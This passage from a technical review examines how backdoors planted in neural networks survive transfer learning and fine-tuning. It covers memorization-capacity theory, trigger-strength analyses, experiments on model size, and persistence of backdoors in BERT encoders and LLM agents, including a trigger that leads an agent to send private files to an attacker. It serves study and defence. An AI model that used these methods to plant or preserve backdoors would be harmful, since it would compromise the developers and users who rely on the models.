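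Their accuracy figures, however, are hard to reconcile with the suggestion that CLIP's features shifted more than ResNet-50's. They also measured each network's accuracy on ImageNet, the source task, after fine-tuning on aerial photographs. With their attack, CLIP's accuracy went from 85.64% to 85.20%, while ResNet-50's fell from 75.58% to 28.96%. If CLIP's features had shifted more, we would expect its accuracy to have fallen more. The suggestion may still be right, because the features could have moved in ways that don't matter for ImageNet's classes, but these figures don't support it. The two networks also differ in design and pretraining data, and either could explain the difference.

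### The results side by side

The studies differ in their attacks, networks, training and measures, so the success rates in the table below are not directly comparable. The distance between tasks is a rough judgement based on how similar their images and classes are.

| Study | Layers retrained | Distance between tasks | Success measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, skin lesions | All | Large: everyday objects to lesions | Share of single-input triggers put in the target class | About 96% after 400 or more passes |
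| Salman and colleagues, yellow square | Last layer only | Varied: ImageNet to several tasks | Share of correctly classified images that the square makes wrong | Clear effect on every task |
| Salman and colleagues, yellow square | All | Varied | Same | Smaller effect, weaker still in networks other than ResNet-18 |
| Salman and colleagues, square shown evenly across classes | All | Varied | Same | Effect removed |
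| Yao and colleagues, faces | Any layer before the one with the fault | Small: celebrities to other people | Share of triggered images put in the target class | 0% |
| *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* | All | Very small: German to Belgian signs | Accuracy on triggered images | BadNets faded slowly; edited weights lost their effect after one pass |
| Li and colleagues | All, repeatedly | Very small: same classes, slowly changing images | Number of updates with success above 50% | Gradual loss; usually gone after one update with the high-rate schedule |
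| Jin and colleagues, older targeted attacks, aerial photographs | All | Large: everyday objects to aerial scenes | Share of all triggered images put in the target class | About 2% to 22% |
| Jin and colleagues, Poison-then-Hide, aerial photographs | All | Large, but anticipated by the attacker | Same | 87% with ResNet-50, 60% with CLIP |
| Jin and colleagues, Poison-then-Hide, handwritten digits | All | Large, with the classes anticipated but not the style of picture | Flip rate | 0.04% |

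## Why a complex model has room for a hidden rule

Clean training often leaves a backdoor in place because ordinary data don't conflict with it. A network can also hold this hidden rule without getting worse at its intended task. The usual explanation is the network's representational complexity, meaning the range of functions it can express. If that range is far larger than the task requires, the network has room for the hidden rule as well.

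### An argument from memorization

Ji and colleagues start from two facts about neural networks. The universal approximation theorem says that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, if the layer is wide enough. Experiments have shown that many deep networks can memorize their entire training sets. A network that can memorize thousands of examples should also be able to memorize the trigger input with the wrong answer. Ji and colleagues picture the tampering as bending a class boundary in feature space. In a complex network, the bend can be so precise that only the trigger and its close variants change class.

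These facts make the argument plausible but don't prove it. By the theorem, some wide network computes the bent boundary, but an attacker may not be able to reach it by slightly changing the weights of a particular trained network. The attack is also harder than memorizing a training set. A network that memorizes random labels can be useless on new images, but the attacker's network must memorize one wrong answer and stay right about nearly everything else. Ji and colleagues showed in experiments that their networks could do this. They say only that memorization "may partially explain" why, and they "postulate" a strong correlation between complexity and the attack's success.

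The argument also suits a single-input trigger better than a pattern, for which bending the boundary around one point is not enough.

### Memorization capacity

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) formalizes the idea, using sets of inputs in place of single inputs. Its theory covers problems with two classes, +1 and −1. Let X be the set of all inputs and D the distribution that ordinary inputs come from. H is the set of classifiers the model can express, and h\* is a member of H that labels every input correctly. A trigger changes an input without changing its correct label. For example, an image of a melanoma should still be labeled melanoma, not mole, after a yellow sticker is added.

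The model can memorize k irrelevant sets on top of h\* if there are k non-empty, non-overlapping sets of inputs X₁, …, Xₖ with the following property. For every choice of labels b₁, …, bₖ, each +1 or −1, H contains a classifier ĥ such that

ĥ(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ, and

Pr[ĥ(x) = h\*(x)] = 1 for x drawn from D

The memorization capacity, written mcap(h\*, H), is the largest number k of sets of inputs that the model can label arbitrarily while staying correct on ordinary data.

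The sets are irrelevant in that ordinary inputs never fall in them. If they did, a classifier that mislabelled one of the sets would make mistakes on ordinary inputs, which would violate the second condition. In the skin example, X₁ could be all photographs of melanomas with a yellow square in the corner. One classifier in H labels them correctly and another labels them "benign", but the two agree on every photograph without a square.

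Memorization capacity can't exceed the VC dimension, a more familiar measure of complexity. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. If we take one point from each of the k sets, the classifiers in H can label these k points in every possible way, so the VC dimension is at least k.

The two measures can be far apart because the VC dimension does not depend on the data, while memorization capacity counts only what is left over once the model has to get the real task right. Manoj and Blum show that the capacity is zero if H contains a single classifier. It can equal the VC dimension if ordinary data consist of one point, because the task then barely constrains the model.

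### When a backdoor is possible

In the main theorem, an attacker adds triggered examples with the wrong label to a training set, and the learner picks any classifier in H that makes no mistakes on the whole set. If, for a given kind of trigger, the model can memorize at least one irrelevant set made up of triggered inputs from outside the target class, then some trigger of that kind gives the attacker a successful backdoor with high probability.

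The proof has two steps. First, because the model can label the triggered set at will, H contains a classifier that fits both the clean and the poisoned examples, so the learner can find one with no training errors. Second, by a standard result in learning theory, a classifier with no errors on enough random examples of one kind will be right on nearly all other examples of that kind. Applying this separately to clean and triggered inputs shows that the classifier gives nearly all clean inputs their correct label and nearly all triggered inputs the attacker's label.

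The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs does not depend on the number of clean ones, so they can be a tiny share of a large training set. A capacity of k lets the attacker plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger. Jia and colleagues planted three separate backdoors in one extractor, which is at least a practical counterpart, although their systems are far outside what the theory covers.

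Manoj and Blum also prove the converse, that no attack can succeed if the capacity is zero. Suppose an attack did succeed. If ordinary inputs fell in the set of triggered inputs with positive probability, the backdoor would cause mistakes on ordinary data, and the attacker couldn't make the error rate as small as they liked. So the set must be irrelevant. But h\* gives the set one label and the backdoored classifier gives it the other, so the model can label it either way. The capacity is therefore at least 1, which contradicts the assumption that it is zero.

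The converse depends on a strict definition of success, which requires arbitrarily small errors on clean inputs. A real attacker may accept losing half a point of accuracy, as happened in several of the attacks in earlier sections. Zero capacity rules out only backdoors that don't reduce accuracy on clean inputs, so a backdoor that reduces it slightly is still possible.

The theorem is about poisoned training data, but the definition also covers an attacker who writes the weights directly. If the capacity is at least 1, H contains a classifier that has the hidden rule and perfect accuracy on clean data. The theory does not cover how hard it is for the attacker to find that classifier's weights.

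### A rule in an unused dimension

Manoj and Blum give a lower bound on the room for a hidden rule in linear classifiers. If inputs have d dimensions and ordinary data occupy only s of them, the memorization capacity is at least d − s. The bound assumes that the data points have bounded magnitude and lie some distance from the class boundary, and that a trigger can add any fixed vector to the input.

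Take d = 3 and s = 2. Each lesion has three measurements, and the third is 0 for every real lesion. The sign of x₁ gives the correct diagnosis, with positive meaning "benign". Compare the correct rule, sign(x₁), with a second rule, sign(x₁ + Kx₃), for K = 5:

| Input | x₁ | x₃ | x₁ | x₁ + 5x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mole | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5, benign | 0.5, benign |
| Ordinary melanoma | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5, malignant | −0.5, malignant |
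| Melanoma with trigger | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5, malignant | 4.5, benign |

The two rules agree on every real lesion, so no test on ordinary data can distinguish them. They can disagree when x₃ is nonzero. If x₁ always lies between −1 and 1, a trigger that sets x₃ to 1 makes the second rule output "benign" every time. The model can therefore label the set of triggered melanomas "benign" with K = 5 or "malignant" with K = 0, which gives it a capacity of at least 3 − 2 = 1. If there were ten measurements and real lesions used only two, the other eight could each hold a separate rule.

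Extra dimensions also reduce what the attacker has to know. If the data use only s of d dimensions, and d is much larger than s, a random direction lies almost entirely outside the dimensions the data use. With s = 100 and d = 10,000, on average only 1% of its squared length falls within them. Manoj and Blum show that such a direction works as a trigger with probability at least 1 − δ if d is at least of order s log(s/δ)/γ², where γ is the distance that ordinary data keep from the boundary. Manoj (2025), in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, lowers this to (s + log(1/δ))/γ². For s = 100 and δ = 0.01, that is about a ninth of the earlier requirement, ignoring the unspecified constants in both results.

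### When the data use every dimension

Now suppose that x₃ varies among real lesions and has nothing to do with the diagnosis. The hidden rule then makes mistakes on ordinary data. If x₁ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and x₃ is spread evenly and independently over its own range, the cost of the rule with K = 5 is:

| Range of x₃ among real lesions | Real lesions that the hidden rule gets wrong |
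|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0% |
| −0.01 to 0.01 | 1.25% |
| −1 to 1 | 45% |

In the last row, the rule is barely better than guessing. A smaller K would do less damage but also weaken the backdoor. With K = 0.1, the rule misclassifies only 2.5% of real lesions, but setting x₃ to 1 changes the answer for only a tenth of melanomas.

Manoj and Blum prove that a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin has zero capacity for a hidden rule of this kind under three conditions. The data must fill a convex region (one without dents or holes), they must come right up to the class boundary, and every input that the attacker can present must lie in the same region. The middle row shows how fragile this protection is in practice, since an attacker can easily use a dimension that real data hardly use.

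More flexible models can have room for a hidden rule even when the data fill the space. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* gives an example with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and classifiers that can switch between the two labels a limited number of times along that line. If the true rule switches s times and the model can switch up to d times, the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. Suppose the true label is −1 below 0.5 and +1 above it, which takes one switch, and the model is allowed five. The model can use the four spare switches to mislabel two isolated points, switching away and back at each.

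This is roughly the argument of Ji and colleagues in a provable form. The answer changes at only one input, which has probability zero, so the change does not affect accuracy. A real trigger has to work despite a little noise, though, and a wrong answer over an interval of width 0.001 would lower accuracy by 0.1%.

### Limiting the size of the weights

A model's capacity to hold a hidden rule depends on which classifiers it may use, so restricting them can leave no room for one. Manoj and Blum prove this for a linear classifier with a limit on the length of its weight vector. Let γ be the largest margin that any linear classifier achieves on the clean data, and suppose the trigger moves an input by at most γ. The learner looks for weights of length at most 1/γ that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. If the training set has enough clean and poisoned examples,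 no such weights exist, so the training error stays above zero and reveals that something is wrong.

A short trigger needs large weights to have a large effect. If an ordinary melanoma scores −1 or lower and the triggered version has to score at least +1, the trigger must raise the score by at least 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a trigger of length γ can do this only if the weight vector has length at least 2/γ, which is twice the limit.

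In the three-measurement example, suppose x₁ is either 1 or −1 for every real lesion, so γ is 1 and the weights (1, 0, 0) just meet the limit. If the trigger sets x₃ to 1, K must be at least 2 for the hidden rule to work. With K = 2, the weights (1, 0, 2) have a length of about 2.24, well over the limit of 1.

To use this test, the learner must know the clean margin in advance and be able to see the training error on the poisoned data. A hospital that trains on data from an untrusted supplier might meet both conditions. A developer who downloads a finished extractor doesn't meet the second, because they never see the poisoned data, and the person who could have checked the training error may be the attacker.

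### Two theories of noisy data

Two papers from 2026 make no sharp distinction between used and unused dimensions. Both model each class as a Gaussian cloud of points around its own centre. In both, an attacker shifts some training examples from one class in a fixed direction and gives them the other class's label. Every direction in such data can contain some variation, so a hidden rule usually has a drawback. The papers analyse how the attack's success depends on the trigger's strength, meaning how far it moves an input.

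In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) study linear models, such as logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions p and training examples n grow together at a fixed ratio κ = p/n. They vary the trigger's strength in the training data, α, and hold its strength at test time fixed, since something like the size of a sticker may limit it.

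Attack success rises with α at first, peaks at some finite strength and then falls. For squared-error loss, the weight that the model puts on the trigger's direction is approximately

Aα / (B + Cα²)

where A, B and C are positive numbers that do not depend on α. If all three equal 1, the weight is 0.5 at α = 1 but only about 0.1 at α = 10. Very strong triggers make the poisoned examples easy to fit, so the model needs only a small weight to classify them as the attacker wants. A weaker trigger at test time, multiplied by this small weight, then has little effect.

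Clean accuracy also rises with α, because the poisoned examples interfere less with learning the real task. This effect depends on dimension. With limited data, random errors in the weights add noise to the model's scores in proportion to κ. In a model fitted to two classes of CIFAR10 images, κ was about 0.32 and this noise made up about 20% of the variance of the scores. A theory that assumes far more examples than dimensions leaves out this noise and doesn't predict the rise in accuracy. The peak in attack success appears whether there are more dimensions than examples, fewer, or far fewer. A backdoor therefore doesn't require high dimension relative to the data, although high dimension changes the size of the effects.

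Flynn and colleagues also find that the model is most sensitive to triggers in the direction where the data vary least. This is a gradual version of the result for unused dimensions. As in the table above, the less real data vary in a direction, the less they counteract a rule that relies on it.

The exact formulas assume squared-error loss and a trigger direction nearly perpendicular to the difference between the classes. For other convex losses, there is a proof of the peak but no simple formula. The same three patterns appeared in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR10 classes, but the theory does not cover deep networks.

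### What a learned feature adds

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, compare a linear model with one that has a single extra part, a squared feature:

f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

Here u is the direction that the feature responds to, and β sets how much it matters. They find no peak because the trigger has the same strength α in training and at test time. In the formula from Flynn and colleagues, multiplying the weight by a test trigger of strength α gives Aα²/(B + Cα²), which keeps rising towards a ceiling.

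Their question is how strong the trigger has to be when the attacker poisons only a small fraction π of one class. In the linear model, the weight on the trigger grows in proportion to πα, and the trigger multiplies it by α again, so its effect on the score grows as πα². In the model with a squared feature, β grows as πα² and the squared feature of a triggered input grows as α², so the effect grows as πα⁴. Keeping each effect constant as π shrinks gives

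linear model: α ∝ π^(−1/2)

squared feature: α ∝ π^(−1/4)

An attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong against the model with the squared feature. The researchers also tested handwritten digits, which they represented by Gaussian clouds fitted to the images. In one comparison with the same trigger strength and amount of poisoning, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the squared feature and 15% of the time without it. Clean accuracy hardly changed in either model.

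The extra feature makes the attack easier but does not raise its maximum success rate. For small π, this maximum is the same for both models and depends only on how well separated the classes are. If the separation gives a clean accuracy of 93.3%, the maximum is about 98.5%.

In this theory, the dimension of the input matters only through five numbers, which describe the strength of the class difference and of the trigger relative to the noise, and how closely the class difference, the trigger and the feature align with one another. Dimension has a large effect if the feature's direction is random and frozen, because the squared overlap between a random direction and the trigger in d dimensions is on average 1/d of its maximum. With 10,000 dimensions, such a feature almost never responds to the trigger. A feature that adapts to the poisoned data during training helps the attacker, and the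 main theorem assumes that it adapts perfectly. When the researchers trained the direction along with everything else, the overlap reached between 60% and 95% of its maximum.

The paper's mathematics implies that a trigger can be weakest in the direction where the data vary least, although its text states the opposite. The required strength is proportional to 1/T, where T² = v · Σ⁻¹v for a trigger direction v and noise covariance Σ, and T is largest where the data vary least. This result is consistent with Flynn and colleagues. The experiments used the direction of greatest variation, where the attack needs the strongest trigger.

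Seddik and Seddik also offer their result as an explanation for the finding that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a language model stays nearly constant as the training corpus grows, but it is only a partial explanation. If the number of poisoned documents is constant, the poisoned fraction π falls towards zero as the corpus grows, and in their theory the attack then fails unless the trigger keeps getting stronger, though the increase can be slow. Manoj and Blum's theorem does give a constant number, because clean data don't counteract a rule in a region that contains no clean data.

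### Room relative to the new task

These theorems all concern a model that learns a backdoor and is then tested on the same task. With a poisoned extractor, the source data determine whether the attacker can hide the rule without lowering accuracy on the original task, but whether the rule can stay hidden after transfer depends on the developer's data.

Suppose a developer starts from the three-measurement classifier with K = 5 and trains it on lesions from a new hospital. If x₃ is also 0 for all of these lesions, training doesn't change K, because the gradients lie in the span of the data. If the new hospital's camera makes x₃ vary between −1 and 1, the hidden rule misclassifies many ordinary lesions, and training on correct labels will shrink K. The model has three weights and the same VC dimension in both cases, but it has room for the hidden rule only when x₃ is 0 throughout the new data.

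Transfer can also create room for a hidden rule, because the new task may not need everything the extractor learned. Salman and colleagues found that their CIFAR10 classifiers responded to chain-link fences, which are a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR10. A narrow downstream data set, such as close-up photographs of skin, probably leaves more of a general-purpose extractor unused than a varied one would.

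A model needs spare capacity to hold a hidden rule without losing accuracy on the new task, but this does not guarantee that the rule will survive. In Manoj and Blum's theorem, the poisoned training examples rule out every classifier without the backdoor. The developer's clean data may fit classifiers both with and without the backdoor, so whether it survives depends on where training starts and how far it moves the weights, which the theory of capacity does not cover.

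A simple head also does not protect the developer when the extractor is frozen. A single linear layer may have little capacity of its own, but the attacker hid the rule in the extractor, which was complex enough to hold it, before the developer chose a head.

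## What experiments on model size show

A network needs spare capacity to hold a hidden rule without losing accuracy, so a larger network might be easier to attack. Size could make a backdoor easier to plant, less likely to reduce accuracy on clean inputs, or more likely to survive retraining. These effects don't have to occur together. For example, a large network might learn a backdoor easily but still lose it easily when a developer fine-tunes the network.

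Experiments measure model size by counting weights, layers or filters. None of the experiments below measures memorization capacity, which depends on the task as well as the network.

### Compressing a face network

Ji and colleagues tested their memorization argument on the face system. They made two smaller versions of the extractor by removing the least important 25% or 50% of its filters and retraining the rest. They attacked all three versions and measured the results in the finished systems. From the smallest version to the largest, the attack success rate grew by 28% and the system's accuracy by 13.3%. Both rose with size at every attack strength they tried.

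The smaller networks were also worse at recognising faces, which could make the attack fail regardless of their capacity, because the attack works best when the new head recognises the reference picture. If the two figures are percentage points, and the full-size network did as well as in the main experiment, halving the filters reduced attack success from 97% to about 69% and accuracy from about 90% to 77%. If the attack fails whenever the system doesn't recognise the reference picture, the lower accuracy would account for about 13 points of the drop in attack success, or roughly half. A less accurate system probably also recognises pictures by smaller margins, which could explain some of the rest.

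Removing the least important filters is a sensible way to reduce spare capacity, but accuracy fell too, so the compression also removed capacity that the task needed.

The test also cannot distinguish a backdoor that never took hold in the small network from one that took hold and then faded, because the researchers measured success only after the developer had retrained every layer.

Ji and colleagues interpret the higher accuracy as a sign that larger networks hide the attack better, but larger networks are often more accurate even without an attack. Measuring how well a network hides the attack would require comparing each poisoned extractor with a clean one of the same size, and the compression test reports only the accuracy of the finished systems. The test does support Ji and colleagues' practical point that a developer who shrinks the extractor for safety may lose accuracy.

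### One picture of the target

Yao and colleagues also attribute a difference in attack success to model capacity. Their latent backdoors almost always worked when the attacker had several pictures of the target. They repeated the attack with only one picture and averaged the results over 20 runs for each task, except the iris task, which had 16.

| Task | Layers in the network | Attack success, several pictures | Attack success, one picture | Change in clean accuracy, one picture |
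|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 | 96.6% | 46.6% | +1.5 points |
| Traffic signs | 8 | 100.0% | 70.1% | −1.1 points |
| Irises | 16 | 100.0% | 78.6% | +0.7 points |
| Faces | 16 | 100.0% | 92.4% | −7.2 points |

The attack's success rate with one picture of the target rises with the number of layers in the network. Yao and colleagues suggest that a larger network gives the attacker more freedom to adjust the features, so the attack can succeed with less information about the target.

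However, the tasks differ as well as the networks. The iris and face attacks started from the same 16-layer network, yet their success rates differ by 13.8 percentage points. The traffic sign and iris rates differ by only 8.5 points, although the iris network has twice as many layers. Yao and colleagues found the same order when they used pictures from other sources, with success rates of 67.1% for traffic signs, 77.1% for irises and 90.0% for politicians' faces. Those tests used the same pairings of network and task, so they don't separate the effect of network size from that of the task.

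The small digit network also had enough room for the backdoor, since the attack worked 96.6% of the time when the attacker had 45 pictures. With only one picture, the attacker lacked information about the target class. A larger network may help make up for missing information, but this result doesn't show that small networks can't hold a backdoor.

The developer kept the affected layers frozen, so the comparison concerns planting and not survival under full fine-tuning.

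### From one million weights to thirty million

The clearest evidence that backdoors are easier to plant in larger models comes from *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021). They studied the kind of training that produced CLIP, in which a network learns to give a picture and its caption similar features. The attacker could add a small number of examples to the training data. Carlini and Terzis trained eight models at each of several sizes.

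Each model's score measured how much more similar its features were for different images with the trigger than for different ordinary images. In one model, pairs of ordinary images had an average similarity of about 0.1, and pairs of triggered images averaged 0.78, about five standard deviations higher. A score near zero means that the trigger doesn't make the features of different images more similar.

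| Weights in the model | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Never successfully backdoored |
| 5 million | Varied between runs, with scores as far apart as 0.3 and 5.4 |
| 30 million | Always backdoored, with scores from 5.1 to 5.9 |

The middle row is hard to explain by a lack of capacity alone. When the attack worked on a model with 5 million weights, it worked about as well as on one with 30 million. A network of that size can therefore hold the backdoor, but training doesn't always find it. Size may matter here because it makes the hidden rule easier to learn, whereas the theory of memorization capacity covers only whether a suitable classifier exists.

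As in the compression test, the larger models were also more accurate. A model with 1 million weights may have been too weak to learn much from either the poisoned or the ordinary captions.

Like Feng and colleagues' similarity figures, the score doesn't show that a new head will put triggered images in the target class. In separate tests, Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor could work when the model classified images by comparing them with text descriptions, yet fail when they trained a new linear head on the model's features. They did not retrain the models on clean data, so these results cover only planting a backdoor, not whether it survives such retraining.

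Carlini and Terzis tested smaller versions of their usual model because larger ones would have cost too much to train. Their results suggest a threshold somewhere between 1 and 30 million weights but don't show what happens above it. Many extractors that developers download are larger than that, such as the lung-nodule model in the first section, which had 46 million weights. If the threshold is similar in other settings, choosing a somewhat smaller popular extractor would offer little protection.

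### When larger models need more poisoned images

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024) report the opposite relation in *Backdoor in Seconds*. Larger models needed more poisoned images for a BadNets attack to succeed more than 90% of the time, and the attack took longer to train into them.

This is another form of the question that Carlini and Terzis studied. If a fixed number of poisoned examples works better on a larger model, a larger model should need fewer of them to reach a given success rate. The two findings therefore conflict, unless something else differed between the experiments.

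The amount of clean data probably doesn't explain the conflict on its own, at least for the kind of training Carlini and Terzis used. Larger models usually train on more clean data, but when Carlini and Terzis varied the amount separately, from 50,000 to 3 million examples, a fixed number of poisoned examples worked equally well across that range in most cases. Other possible explanations are the design of the networks, the length of training and whether the networks learned from labels or captions. The text of *Backdoor in Seconds* doesn't name the models or data behind its comparison, so it is hard to tell which of these matters.

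Guo and colleagues use the finding to argue that traditional poisoning is impractical against large pretrained models. Their argument applies to an attacker who has to get images into someone else's training set, but not to one who alters a finished extractor's weights, as in Ji and colleagues' attack.

### More than eleven thousand poisoned classifiers

Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, compared four standard image networks on three data sets, training 11,120 classifiers with backdoors and 60 without. They conclude that large models with high capacity are more vulnerable. VGG-19 was usually the easiest to attack, especially when very little of the data was poisoned. With more poisoned data, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet became about as easy to attack. This suggests that size has more effect on how much poisoned data an attack needs than on how well the attack can eventually work.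 These results point in the opposite direction from those of Guo and colleagues.

However, attack success didn't consistently follow model size across the four networks. AlexNet was the hardest to attack on all three data sets, although it has about 60 million weights, roughly as many as ResNet-152 and several times as many as GoogLeNet. Attack success was close to zero when the researchers froze AlexNet's feature extractor and trained only the last layer, but it rose when they trained all three layers of the classifier. Abad and colleagues accept that capacity can't fully explain AlexNet's resistance. They suspect its dropout layers, which switch off random units during training, play a part, but say they aren't sure.

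The comparison may also partly reflect how much of each network could change. In the three networks other than AlexNet, the researchers froze most layers but kept training the batch-normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through the extractor. AlexNet has no such layers, so its frozen extractor could not adapt to the trigger at all.

Seddik and Seddik give a cleaner example of this effect. They trained a neural network in two ways without changing its size, once with nearly fixed features and once with features that adapted to the data. The attack worked with a weaker trigger when the features could adapt, at every level of poisoning they tested, on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR10.

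Abad and colleagues also conclude that backdoors are easier to plant when a network trains from scratch than when it starts from pretrained weights. This finding is about backdoors planted during transfer, because their attacker poisons the developer's own data and the extractor arrives clean. If most of the extractor is frozen, that attacker has to fit the backdoor into the few layers that still train. An attacker who poisons an extractor before releasing it has already trained the backdoor into it. The finding therefore isn't evidence that transfer learning protects developers from poisoned extractors, or that a complex extractor can't carry a backdoor into their models.

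### Does size hide the damage?

Abad and colleagues trained a clean version of each network, so their results can show whether larger networks lose less accuracy when backdoored. The table gives the change in clean accuracy at the highest level of poisoning they tested and orders the networks by approximate number of weights.

| Network | Weights | Handwritten digits | CIFAR10 | TinyImageNet, 200 classes |
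|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 6 million | −0.17 points | −0.36 points | −0.28 points |
| ResNet-152 | 60 million | −0.64 points | −0.32 points | −2.06 points |
| AlexNet | 60 million | −0.19 points | −0.77 points | −0.84 points |
| VGG-19 | 140 million | +0.21 points | −0.25 points | −0.33 points |

Accuracy loss shows no steady trend with model size. VGG-19, the largest network, lost little accuracy, and GoogLeNet, by far the smallest, lost about as little. ResNet-152 lost the most, and it was also the most accurate network on TinyImageNet. Abad and colleagues suggest that the loss may be worse for strong models and large data sets, the opposite of what we would expect from the capacity explanation. Most changes are under one point, and VGG-19's apparent gain on digits is well within the variation between runs.

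The other studies with clean baselines don't show a consistent benefit from size either. In Yao and colleagues' one-picture test, accuracy fell by 7.2 points for faces and rose by 0.7 for irises, though both used the same 16-layer network. Guo and colleagues trained BadNets backdoors into a vision transformer with more than 86 million weights and into ResNet-50, which has about 25 million. The transformer's accuracy fell by 4.37 points on CIFAR10 and 2.25 on traffic signs, compared with 0.26 and 0.53 for ResNet-50. But the transformer was much less accurate on CIFAR10 to begin with, which suggests it was poorly suited to training from scratch on such a small data set and makes the comparison weak evidence about size.

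### Does a backdoor last longer in a larger network?

*Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best available comparison of backdoor survival in image networks. The researchers took three networks pretrained on ImageNet, trained them on poisoned pictures of flowers or poisoned CIFAR10 images, and then retrained them on a smaller clean set for the same task. Two of the networks, NASNet and NASNet-Mobile, come from the same family of designs and have about 89 million and 5 million weights, respectively. The third was ResNet-50.

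Clean retraining greatly reduced attack success in ResNet-50, NASNet-Mobile and NASNet without harming accuracy. But with a black square as the trigger, NASNet still classified almost 20% of triggered images from other classes as the target class, far more than the other two models did.

The networks had different backdoor success rates before retraining, so this result may not show that a larger network retains a backdoor for longer. On flowers, NASNet-Mobile was by far the hardest of the three to poison, so its backdoor was weaker from the start. In a hypothetical case where retraining removes 70% of a backdoor's successes in both networks, a larger network that starts at a 60% success rate ends at 18%, and a smaller one that starts at 20% ends at 6%. The larger network has the higher final rate even though retraining was equally effective on both.

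A backdoor's initial strength also affects its survival in language models, according to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026). Its analysis uses the same gradient rule that Wei and colleagues used. A network that learned the backdoor more thoroughly starts with a lower backdoor loss and may need more retraining before the attack fails.

Truong and colleagues also kept the same classes throughout, so the networks did not have to adapt to a new task. By contrast, in the transfer tests by Jin and colleagues, the attack was weaker on CLIP than on ResNet-50, although their version of CLIP has about three times as many weights. Size may not be the reason for this difference, but larger networks evidently do not always keep a backdoor better.

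Experiments on language models have not settled the question either. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that model size hardly affected the number of poisoned samples needed to plant a backdoor. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), one type of backdoor survived fine-tuning better in larger models.

The only direct evidence that model size helps an attacker concerns planting the backdoor. It comes mainly from Carlini and Terzis, and Guo and colleagues contradict it. Direct measurements of whether size makes a backdoor easier to hide show no clear trend. A comparison by Truong and colleagues suggests that size may affect whether a backdoor survives transfer learning, but no experiment covered here separates the effect of size from that of the backdoor's initial strength.

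### A test that would isolate complexity

A better experiment would use one network design at several widths, all trained on the same source data. The source task should be easy enough for even the narrowest network to do well, so that differences in accuracy don't get mixed up with differences in size. Each poisoned extractor would need a counterpart trained the same way but without the backdoor.

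The researchers would apply the same attack to extractors of every width and measure its success before any fine-tuning, using the same type of new head on frozen features, to test whether size makes the backdoor easier to plant. They would also compare the accuracy of each poisoned extractor with that of its clean twin, on both the source task and the new one, to test whether size hides the damage.

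To test survival, researchers could fine-tune every layer on the same clean data and compare extractors whose backdoors were equally strong at the start. But a narrow network with a strong backdoor may be an outlier, so it would be safer to record many runs at each width and plot the flip rate after fine-tuning against the flip rate before it. If equally strong backdoors lasted longer in wider networks, size would be helping them survive. The models with 5 million weights in Carlini and Terzis show why a few runs would not be enough.

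The learning rate also needs care because how far the weights move during fine-tuning affects whether a backdoor survives. A rate that suits a narrow network may move a wide network's weights much less or much more. The researchers could repeat the fine-tuning at several rates and compare networks that fit the new data equally well.

Even this would test size rather than spare capacity. To separate the two, the researchers could keep the network the same and make the source task harder, for example by adding classes or more varied pictures. By Manoj and Blum's account, the backdoor should then be harder to plant, or should lower clean accuracy more, even though the number of weights hasn't changed. If the harder task made no difference, the advantage of large networks would more likely come from how easily they learn than from their spare capacity.

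## When a whole language model is adapted

Developers who reuse an image extractor train a new head for it, but those who reuse a language model often keep the whole model. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its last layer scores every token in the vocabulary, so it works for any task whose answers are text. For example, a developer can train the model to classify film reviews by generating the word "positive" or "negative", without adding a head.

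The developer in *BadNets* threw away the layers that linked the trigger to an answer, but a developer who adapts a whole language model keeps them. Because no new head has to classify triggered text, the attacker doesn't need to give it the features of an ordinary example of the target. The target can also be something other than a class in the new task, such as a fixed sentence or, in an agent (a language model that acts through software tools), a command that sends private files to the attacker.

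On the other hand, the backdoor may have to survive more rounds of training. After pretraining on text, a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) often follows, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Different companies may run different stages. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* gives the example of Composer 2, a coding model that the company Cursor built from another developer's model, Kimi K2.5, with further pretraining, a short round of SFT and a large amount of RL.

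The gradient argument still applies because it doesn't depend on what a network's outputs represent. Clean text rarely contains the trigger, and whether a clean training step weakens the backdoor still depends on the inner product of the two gradients. The margin argument applies only when the developer adds a new head, as does the need for triggered inputs to resemble the target class.

### Text encoders, and how deep the backdoor sits

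Developers add a new head to text encoders such as BERT. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) showed that a backdoor in an encoder's weights could survive fine-tuning for sentiment analysis, toxicity detection and spam detection.

A year later, Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, found that fine-tuning could also remove such backdoors. BERT stores a list of numbers for each token. If the trigger word never occurs in the developer's texts, its list gets no gradient, much like the second weight that stayed at 4 in the two-weight classifier. But every text passes through the layers above, so fine-tuning changes those layers and can break the backdoor there. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old ability while learning a new one.

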